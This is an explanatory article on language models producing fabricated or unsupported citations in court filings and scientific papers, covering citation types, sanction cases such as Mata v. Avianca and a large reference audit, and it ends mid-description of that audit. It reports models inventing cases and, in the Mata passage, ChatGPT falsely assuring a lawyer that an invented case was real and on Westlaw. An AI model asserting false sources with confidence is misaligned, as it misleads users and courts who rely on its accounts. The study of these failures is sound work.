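# Fabricated sources and confident errors when language models are used for legal advice and scientific explanation

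## What courts and scientists use citations for, and how a model's citation can be false

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Its developers then train it further to answer requests, which is called post-training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to draft court filings, get legal advice, write scientific papers and explain research. The answers usually sound expert and often cite sources, but some of those sources do not exist, and others do not contain what the model attributes to them. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a federal court in New York penalised lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *Who Checks the Citations?*, by the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), counts more than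 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

*Hallucination* is the usual name for model output that is false or unsupported but reads as fact. It covers wrong dates and garbled explanations as well as invented sources. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it likens a program to a mind. A *fabricated citation* refers to a case, statute or paper that does not exist. An *unsupported citation* refers to a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for.

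How a model's citation can be false depends largely on whether the model can search. Training leaves a model with billions of numerical settings, not a store of documents, so without a search tool it has no copy of a judgment to consult. It produces a case name, a volume number and a page number the way it produces every other word, as a likely continuation of the text so far. With *retrieval*, the software around the model first searches a database or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model answers from those. A source retrieved from a legal database almost certainly exists, but it may not support the sentence that cites it.

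### What a citation does

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, past court decisions form part of the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court must follow a binding earlier decision even if that decision was wrong about the law, unless the court has the power to overrule it. Lawyers call a source that a court must or may follow *authority*.

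A federal court must follow the higher courts that cover its location, according to *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide from Georgetown University's law school. A federal trial court in North Carolina, for example, must follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court. A Sixth Circuit decision binds federal trial courts in Ohio but is only persuasive in North Carolina, where a judge may follow it if the reasoning is convincing. Trial court decisions don't bind other courts. A citation to the right appeals decision can therefore settle a legal argument, and Liu and colleagues treat a fabricated citation as equivalent to made-up law.

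The only part of a decision that binds later courts is its *holding*, the legal point that the court decided. Judges' other remarks, called obiter dicta, are not binding. Judges rarely label the holding in a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That ruling could cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if its maker is careless, and a reader has to work out which from the judgment as a whole.

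A scientific citation directs the reader to the evidence behind a claim, such as the data, method or proof. The reader may check that evidence and disagree, because science has no hierarchy like that of the courts, and nobody has to accept a finding because a famous journal printed it. When the cited paper does not exist, the claim appears to have evidence that it lacks.

### The parts of a citation

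According to Martin (2013), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, a legal citation has to identify the document and the part of it that the writer means, let readers find it in whatever sources they have, and give them enough information to decide whether to look it up. It also has to be short. LexisNexis, a commercial legal database, lists eight parallel references for one 1989 Supreme Court decision on copyright, but a lawyer needs only one, 490 U.S. 730.

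In the citation *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, 995 F.2d 346, 354 (2d Cir. 1993), the name comes from the first party on each side. "995 F.2d 346" means that the case begins on page 346 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. A reporter is a published series of court decisions. The number 354 is the page cited, which lawyers call a pincite. The parentheses contain the year and the court, which is the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states.

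A writer states a case's holding in the sentence that the citation supports. The citation itself doesn't contain the holding, so a reader has to open the case to see whether the statement is fair. In the Second Circuit's *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co* (1993), a trial judge had put 48 asbestos claims, picked from 600, before a single jury. The evidence on damages alone took four months. Keene Corporation, whose subsidiary had made some of the asbestos, appealed one of the awards, and the appeals court ordered a new trial because the joint trial had gone too far. On page 354, the judges call their holding "narrow" and decline to condemn all joint asbestos trials. A later federal opinion, *In re Asbestos Litigation*, quotes that passage. A state ruling published by the New York Courts also quotes page 354, for its warning against sacrificing fairness to speed, and cites pages 351–352 for the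 factors a judge should weigh before joining claims. That ruling uses *Malcolm* as persuasive authority, because the Second Circuit does not bind New York's state courts.

A scientific reference serves the same purpose as a legal citation but has different parts. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper by two computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, includes this one in its reference list: Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho (2024), *Large Legal Fictions*, *Journal of Legal Analysis* 16(1), 64–93, DOI 10.1093/jla/laae003. The reference gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, followed by the DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent code that the publisher registers for the article. The digits before the slash identify the registrant and the rest identifies the article. Anyone can enter the code in a free lookup service to reach the article's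 page. Most scientific references have no pincite, so a reader who follows this one has to search all thirty pages for the relevant passage.

### Five types of false citation

Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations they found in court filings into five types, and one citation can combine several. The table adds a scientific counterpart for each type and shows what a checker has to do.

| Type | In a court filing | In a scientific paper | How to check |
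|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | No case matches the citation | No journal published the paper, and the DOI leads nowhere | Look it up |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reporter reference belong to different cases | The DOI opens a different paper from the one named | Look it up and compare |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | The book or article is right, but the page, table or chapter is wrong | Open a copy with the printed page numbers |
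| Misquotation | The opinion does not contain the quoted words | The paper does not contain the quoted sentence or figure | Search the full text |
| Misrepresented content | The court did not decide what the filing says it decided | The authors did not find what the citing paper says they found | Read the source and judge |

In the simplest example, a self-represented litigant (someone without a lawyer) in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a reference number from Westlaw, another commercial database, but the number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York.

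Mismatches of this sort can look very convincing. The Princeton group also had ChatGPT models draft legal documents, and it gives *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, supposedly a 1993 Second Circuit decision, as an example of a false citation. The volume and page exist, and the court and year fit, but page 348 is the third page of *Malcolm*. A judge who looks up the citation for law on subpoenas will find an asbestos case, while a checker who only confirms that volume 995 has a page 348 will miss the error.

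In the group's test material, the researchers changed "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511", which is a clearer example of a wrong page number than the Ohio case they use. The lawyer in that case had left page numbers out, and the judge warned that the court would disregard citations without them.

In a Colorado case, the plaintiff quoted a line about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. The decision concerns courts' inherent power to punish bad faith, but it does not contain the quoted line. A Pennsylvania defence lawyer made a larger error by citing a real case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words. The opinion does not address that question.

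A citation to a non-existent case is fabricated, and so, usually, is one with a mismatched name, because no case of that name appears at the cited location. Misrepresented content makes a citation unsupported. A wrong page or a reworded quotation may not affect the legal point. When the group measured how often ChatGPT models produce false citations, it counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so its rates are a lower bound.

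### What it costs to find each one

A failed database search shows that a case does not exist only if the database is complete. CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions run by a non-profit, lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the missing citations had Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A failed search on CourtListener is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove fabrication. Commercial services cover the missing cases but charge up to $100 per query. Canada's free national database, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

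Wrong page numbers are easy to check with a subscription but harder without one, because free copies of opinions often lack the printed page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. When the Princeton group tested automatic checkers, the programs missed wrong page numbers more often than any other error, including misrepresented holdings. This reflects access to page numbers more than the intellectual difficulty of the check.

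Misrepresented content is different because looking up the citation doesn't settle it. Suppose a brief cites *Malcolm* at page 354 for the rule that courts may never try asbestos claims together. The name, volume, pages, court and year are all correct, but reading page 354 shows that the statement is false. Other instances are less clear. A senior legal expert on the Princeton team reviewed 40 of the group's labels for misrepresented content and agreed with 95% of them; the rest were borderline.

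Scientific references are also easier to look up than to verify. Checking a DOI is free, but the full text may be behind a paywall, and deciding whether it supports a claim can take knowledge of the field. If a paper cited *Large Legal Fictions* for the error rate of commercial legal search tools, every detail of the reference could be correct, but the claim would be false because the study tested general-purpose models.

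### Whether the authority licenses the claim

A citation can pass all five of these checks and still mislead. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that legal hallucination is best understood as a failure of *legal warrant*, meaning that the cited authority does not justify the claim for the particular court and date.

In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a model whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The model says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That answer and citation would be right if the opponent were a private company, because the rule sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so a litigant who believed the model on day 40 would abandon an appeal they could still file.

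Taranukhin and Shwartz write warrant as a three-term relation, $W(c, a, k)$, where $c$ is a claim that could change what the user does, $a$ is the authority, and $k$ is the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it. In the appeal example, $c$ and $a$ stay the same, but the claim is no longer warranted when $k$ changes from a private company to a federal agency.

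They list eight failures. The first two, citing sources that do not exist and citing real sources that do not support the claim, roughly correspond to the Princeton types. The others are presenting persuasive material as binding, applying law from the wrong jurisdiction, relying on outdated law, ignoring the stage of the case, accepting a false premise in the question, and giving confident advice where the authority is missing or conflicting. A model could quote *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* word for word on the test for abortion restrictions and still be wrong about the law in 2026, because the Supreme Court has overruled *Casey*.

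They would also score errors by the harm they can do. If each claim $c$ has a weight $w(c)$, an answer's error is

$$\frac{\sum_c w(c)\,\mathbb{1}[c\text{ is unwarranted}]}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for an unwarranted claim and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer makes three claims, a deadline with weight 3 and two minor points with weight 1 each, and only the deadline is wrong. A plain count gives an error of one third. The weighted score is three fifths.

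Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that retrieving real legal text does not solve the problem, because finding a text does not show that it supports the claim, especially if the search missed an exception. In the appeal example, a model that retrieved only the 30-day rule would cite a real text but miss the 60-day rule that the user needed. Refusing to answer does not help much either, since the user still would not learn the 60-day rule. The expert time needed for testing is a more serious difficulty. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first test set of 250 questions would take experts 125 to 250 hours, and more if the questions are hard.

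Their evidence so far is thin. They wrote six questions and three answers to each by hand, which yielded 42 pairs of claim and authority, and they tested no model. The exercise shows that a citation can pass a check for existence and fail on warrant, but not how often models make such mistakes. They accept this, and add that their case would weaken if scoring for warrant rarely changed the results of simpler tests. Even without the exercise, the rules about which decisions bind which courts imply that a real citation can fail on warrant. This also complicates comparisons of error rates, since the same answers can contain few invented cases and still score badly on a test of warrant.

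## Court cases in which fabricated citations were filed

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives international air passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers answered that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

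Steven Schwartz, who wrote that answer, had practised law for about 30 years and said he had worked only in state courts. The case had moved to a federal court where he could not appear, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that the firm's legal database gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, and he turned to ChatGPT. Schwartz had never used it before and thought it was a "super search engine", but in early 2023 it could not search.

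He first told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it produced general statements without cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that fitted his argument. The research prompts that Castel quotes include no question about whether courts accept the argument.

LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, after reviewing it for style. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases it cited, and listed seven. LoDuca passed their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. At some point Schwartz had looked up one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up".

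In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine of the cited decisions. The lawyers filed eight documents, six of which ChatGPT had invented, and said they could not find the ninth.

The invented opinions look plausible at a glance. *Varghese* has a docket number, a page in the *Federal Reporter* and a panel of three real appeals judges, but one of them sits on a different court, and both the docket number and the reporter reference lead to other cases. The opinion opens with a claim over the death of George Varghese but then describes how an airline kept Anish Varghese off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another of the six, cites itself as precedent.

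Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and in the popular version of the story he relied on its assurance. His screenshots include the question "Is Varghese a real case", and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It is less clear when he asked. In his affidavit of May 25, he suggested that the replies had misled him before he filed. In his declaration of June 6, he put the exchange after May 4, by which time the court had the invented opinions and Judge Castel had threatened sanctions. Castel treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith.

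That finding mattered because the judge acted on his own initiative, which in his court requires bad faith for a sanction. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper in a federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. If an opponent complains of a breach, carelessness can be enough for a sanction. The judge found bad faith in both lawyers. LoDuca had not read any of the cases he cited and, to get more time, had said he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. Schwartz had concealed that he could not find *Varghese*. The judge wrote that if the lawyers had owned up in March or April, the record "would look quite different".

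On June 22, 2023, the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. The rule limits penalties to what is needed to deter a repetition, and he noted that the lawyers had clean records, had not acted for money, were sincerely embarrassed and had already received extensive publicity. He also ordered them to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day, holding that a bankruptcy cannot pause the treaty's deadline, so honest research would probably not have saved the claim.

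Such citations spread easily. According to a footnote, the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves.

### Expert witnesses and their references

Scientific references reach courts through expert witnesses. In 2024 Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged a Minnesota law that restricts deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) meant to influence an election. The state's Attorney General defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies technology and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

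Hancock had written bullet points and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn them into paragraphs. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), he explained that he had left "[cite]" in his notes as a reminder to add a reference. GPT-4o supplied references instead, and he did not check them.

In January 2025, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the whole of Hancock's expert declaration for the state because it cited fake sources. She accepted that this was an innocent mistake and did not object to his using AI. Hancock stood by his substantive claims, but he had made them under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that he normally uses software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so here. She refused to let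 the state file a corrected version, though she admitted its other expert declaration.

In August 2026, a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert whose report cited academic articles that AI had made up, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). A month earlier, the court had sanctioned the lawyer on the same side over dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, withdrew an expert from a Louisiana case after the state's lawyers alleged fabrications in the expert's report, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Pulls Expert After Allegations of AI Fabrications*.

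A language model can also introduce errors when formatting a citation to a genuine source. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers accused Anthropic, which makes Claude, of infringing their copyright in song lyrics. In April 2025 an Anthropic data scientist filed a declaration about how large a sample of Claude's conversations the company should hand over. One of Anthropic's outside lawyers had found a genuine article in *The American Statistician* to support the declaration, and asked Claude to format the citation from its link. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

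The law firm's check missed the error, and the publishers' lawyers told the judge that no such article existed. The magistrate judge struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and wrote that the mistake weakened the credibility of the whole declaration. The link opened a real article on the right subject, so testing only the link would not have revealed the error.

### A legal research product

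Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, used a product for lawyers, whereas Schwartz and Hancock used a general-purpose chatbot. The court had appointed Howe to represent John Farris, who had pleaded guilty and was appealing a sentence increase he received for leading others in drug trafficking. Howe filed the main brief on October 21, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*.

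A member of Howe's staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to get a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The appeal judges first became suspicious because the file he sent them was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit questioned three passages in the main brief. Each cites a real authority, but the quoted words do not appear in it. The judges looked for similar language elsewhere and found none, which made a mix-up of sources unlikely. The brief also misstated what two of the cases decided. Howe claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but it had upheld the increase. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did overturn an increase, but over a counting rule that had no bearing on Farris, and the defendant had conceded that he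 supervised others.

False descriptions of real authorities are consistent with a tool that uses retrieval, but the opinion does not record whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw for this draft or relied only on the uploaded documents and the model's training. *Farris* shows that a legal product can produce unsupported citations, but it is weak evidence about retrieval.

The judges held that citing real cases did not excuse Howe. They denied him his fee for the appeal, removed him from the case, and referred him for possible discipline. They also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, which delayed a decision on Farris's sentence.

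### Lawyers on both sides

Opposing lawyers have an interest in finding errors, and in *Mata* Avianca's lawyers questioned the fabricated citations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, neither side caught the other's fabricated citations. The city's lawyers cited four cases that do not exist, and the lawyers for Tom Withers cited two. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this when she could not find the cases, and the lawyers learned of the problem from her order of December 2025.

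On each side, a lawyer from another state wrote the briefs, which carried a local lawyer's signature. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts. She told the court that she had not known AI could make up cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used research software that, as she first explained, covered the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. She had not followed her firm's written policy that lawyers must verify the software's output. The two local lawyers did not know that their colleagues had used AI, and neither checked the citations.

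Williams pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, adopting an Alabama federal court's view that real support for such a statement is "a stroke of pure luck" and that leniency for it would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions to skip the checking.

On June 8, 2026, Judge Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. She ordered Wilson to pay $2,500 and Williams $3,500, and barred both from taking cases in that court for two years. She found the two local lawyers careless but not dishonest and ordered them to pay $1,000 each. She had already cancelled the trial, which was due in March, and both clients now needed new lawyers. Withers had until August 7 to find one or choose to represent himself,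 or she would dismiss his claim.

Wilson apologised to Aycock in January 2026, but in March, after the hearing, she filed two more documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

### A correction that kept the errors

Another set of lawyers filed a corrected brief that was still wrong. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that campaigns against pornography, represented a woman identified as JD2 in a lawsuit against Nevada brothels. After losing a ruling, her lawyers asked the judge to reconsider. Masnick (2026) is a harsh critic of NCOSE, but *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* quotes enough of Judge Andrew Gordon's resulting sanctions order for readers to follow what happened.

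The local lawyer, Jason Guinasso, had used AI, and the request for reconsideration contained invented sources and quotations. The defendant, Bistro, pointed them out. JD2's lawyers replied in a brief that these complaints were quibbling. That brief also contained misquotations. Bistro reported those too, and about a month later an NCOSE lawyer filed amended versions of both documents.

The amended request cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and a real case, *Marcum*, for a point it does not address. The lawyers cited both to support their central argument, that under Nevada law a contract made under threat is void from the start and not merely open to cancellation. JD2's new local lawyer later told the judge that he could find no Nevada law to support that argument. Masnick says the amended brief contained "more fake cases", but Gordon writes that it "still" contained them, which suggests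 that the lawyers had failed to remove old errors and had not necessarily added new ones.

Guinasso accepted responsibility and asked to bear any penalty alone. Gordon refused because six NCOSE lawyers were working on the case and some of them were supposed to check the citations. They had not read the brief in which Bistro listed the errors. Gordon ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees.

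### Errors in judges' own rulings

A false citation does more harm once a judge has adopted it. American trial judges often sign orders that one side's lawyer has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce, the wife asked the trial court to reopen the case because she had not received proper notice of it. The judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted the order.

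When the wife appealed and pointed this out, Lynch filed a brief with 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. He cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside the order, which had relied on nonexistent law. The court sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500.

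Two federal judges withdrew their own rulings the following month. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had let a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix proceed. A lawyer then wrote to him that the opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cited cases and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that the law does not contain.

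Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Each judge said his office had put the draft on the public record before the usual review. Lawyers in both cases quickly noticed the errors.

### A litigant without a lawyer

Grant Saxena represented himself in a federal lawsuit in Nevada, which the judge dismissed with prejudice, meaning that he cannot bring the same claims again. He asked her to reconsider, and she refused. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's table of court decisions and rules on AI, she counted his use of AI-generated cases, and his refusal to accept responsibility for them, among his "abusive litigation tactics". She added that she might have been willing just to warn him if the AI cases had been the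 only problem.

Saxena then filed a second request, which began "Plaintiff, Dr. [Your Full Name], respectfully moves this Court". He had forgotten to fill in his name. In *Saxena v. Martinez-Hernandez* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada), the judge quotes the line as further evidence of AI use. She denied the request on May 14, 2025, and barred further filings in the case, according to *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* (Mealey's, 2025).

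Saxena therefore lost his whole lawsuit, a worse outcome than any of the fines above, but the invented cases were only part of the reason. They were more central in *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), in which a Missouri appeals court dismissed a litigant's appeal over a brief with multiple fabricated citations.

### Which tool produced the error

All of these cases are known because someone looked for a source and reported that it was missing or wrong. Nobody knows how many false citations passed unnoticed, or how many AI-assisted filings contained none, so even a complete database of court decisions would not be enough to calculate an error rate.

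Court records are also a poor guide to which model made a mistake. Judges often have to infer that a lawyer used AI. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 after concluding that she had used it to draft most or all of a reply brief and had not been forthcoming when asked. The Judiciary of Guam's *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026) cites a New York court that rejected a lawyer's "vehement" denial partly because of the nature of the citations. It also cites a Nebraska case in which the lawyer blamed a "wrong draft", but the court assumed unverified AI use because the lawyer's duty of candour was the same either way. The Georgia judges in *Shahid* also only inferred that AI was involved.

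That inference is usually reasonable when several cited cases do not exist, because people seldom invent whole decisions by accident. It is weaker for a wrong page number or a misreported holding, since lawyers made those errors long before ChatGPT. Even when a lawyer admits using AI, the record may name the product but not the underlying model. Hancock identified GPT-4o, but Wilson named only First Drafts, and the order in *Withers* does not name Williams's software.

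## How often fabricated citations turn up in court decisions and published papers

### Charlotin's database

Most published figures on fabricated citations in court come from the AI Hallucination Cases database. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 after noticing in class how little data there was. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds decisions through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

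Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had made up, usually a citation but sometimes an argument. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Each entry gives the court, the date, the kind of party, the tool if anyone named it, the kinds of error and the outcome, which is often just a warning.

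Whether a case gets on the list depends heavily on what the judge writes. In the Kansas case *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned the plaintiff but did not establish whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking program, which flagged at least two fabrications. The case would not be on the list if the judge had not raised the subject.

The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, 979 in late January 2026, 2,184 on October 10 and 2,334 by November 23. A running total can hardly fall, so it is a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. Robert's quarterly figures do fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases when it was a little over half gone.

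Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He may be right, but the figures for recent quarters are incomplete. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they go by date of decision, as they appear to, about 944 of the 2,334 decisions date from before 2026. That would be a third more than he had found by the end of 2025, so many were added later. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's.

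Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. In *Farris*, the ruling came more than five months after the brief. Many decisions from the summer of 2026 must therefore concern documents drafted with models from late 2025 or early 2026.

Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a list of UK cases, is more worried. In February 2025 he knew of two or three cases in the UK, and he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee reports his hundredth entry and writes that he "was proved wrong". His criteria are looser than Charlotin's, since he includes suspected and disputed cases.

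### Who files them

Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the whole database on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 American entries (Vaquill AI, 2026). Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to the download date.

A year earlier, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn had found 160 American cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. Both groups grew more than fivefold in the following year, and the self-represented share hardly changed. In Lee's British collection, 64% of entries involve self-represented litigants and 18% involve lawyers. He could not clearly classify the other 18%. Almost half of his entries come from the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier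 Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer. He warns that his percentages describe the collection and are not error rates for the two groups.

To find out which lawyers get caught, Pfefferkorn looked up each lawyer's firm in the court order or docket for the 114 lawyer cases, dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total was 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the errors in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. The rest, such as bankruptcy and family matters, did not fit either label. Five lawyers appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

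Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads and little support, and that AI tools appear to help with both. This is plausible, but the 90% figure would be more informative alongside the share of court filings that small firms produce. She describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so small firms would make up much of any sample of lawyers in court. Large firms may also have staff who catch errors before filing, in which case their lawyers could be using AI just as carelessly when drafting.

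The data on which tools were used are weaker still. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases included the tool's name. Of those, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw tools, the second most common. In the October 2026 download, 117 of the 587 lawyer entries included a tool's name. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mentioned Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT could appear most often simply because many lawyers use it.

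### The missing denominator

The number of decisions in the database depends on at least four quantities:

$$D = F \times a \times r \times d$$

Here $F$ is the number of court filings, $a$ is the share drafted with AI, and $r$ is the share of those that contain fabricated material. The last factor, $d$, is the chance that someone notices the fabrication, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The database supplies only $D$, not the fabrication rate $r$.

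The number of court decisions about fabricated citations can rise even as models improve. Suppose AI-assisted filings in some court rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, while better models cut the share with fabrications from 2% to 0.5%. The number of filings with fabrications would still rise from 20 to 50.

There is some evidence that the use of AI to draft complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, has risen a lot. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its RegLab examined complaints from four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI-assisted drafting went from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. San Francisco's figure was also above a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without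 Lawyers* (2026), which notes that neither figure covers debt collection cases.

Those estimates depend on programs that try to recognise AI-written text, which are unreliable on legal boilerplate. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. To address this, the Stanford team calibrated the detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, where the invented cases make AI use almost certain, and on documents from before ChatGPT. They then estimated how many new complaints resemble the first group more than the second, and they describe the result as conservative. The estimate still can't supply the value missing from the formula, because complaints usually cite far fewer cases than briefs, where most fabricated citations turn up.

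Nobody has measured $d$, but it has probably risen since 2023. After *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers knew that a case they couldn't find might not exist, which Avianca's lawyers had no reason to expect. Press coverage of the database brings Charlotin more tips, and he and others now have software that checks citations. Some of the growth between 2023 and 2025 must come from people looking harder for fake citations. The fall in 2026 could reflect a drop in $d$, if judges have started to strike out fake citations without writing about them at length. The database doesn't provide a way to distinguish this explanation from Charlotin's own.

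### Matching 111 million references

Published science is easier to audit, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection of papers without waiting for someone to complain. In the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues from Cornell, Berkeley and other universities collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published between January 2020 and 2025.

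The papers came from three preprint servers, which host papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles run by the US National Library of Medicine. The preprint servers were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The group took a random tenth of the PubMed Central articles.

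The researchers checked only titles and excluded references that had none. Their software searched for each title in the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues of research, and compared it with the 20 most similar entries. It accepted a match if the titles differed by at most three characters, if one title began or ended with the other, or if the overall difference was small relative to their length. This matched 95.1% of the references.

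Many of the others were news stories, reports or badly parsed text. The group used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove items that weren't academic works and to re-extract titles that had been extracted incorrectly. That left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it was listed there as a paper or if at least three other entries cited the same title. They required three because Google Scholar also creates entries from reference lists, so an invented title can appear there just because one paper cited it.

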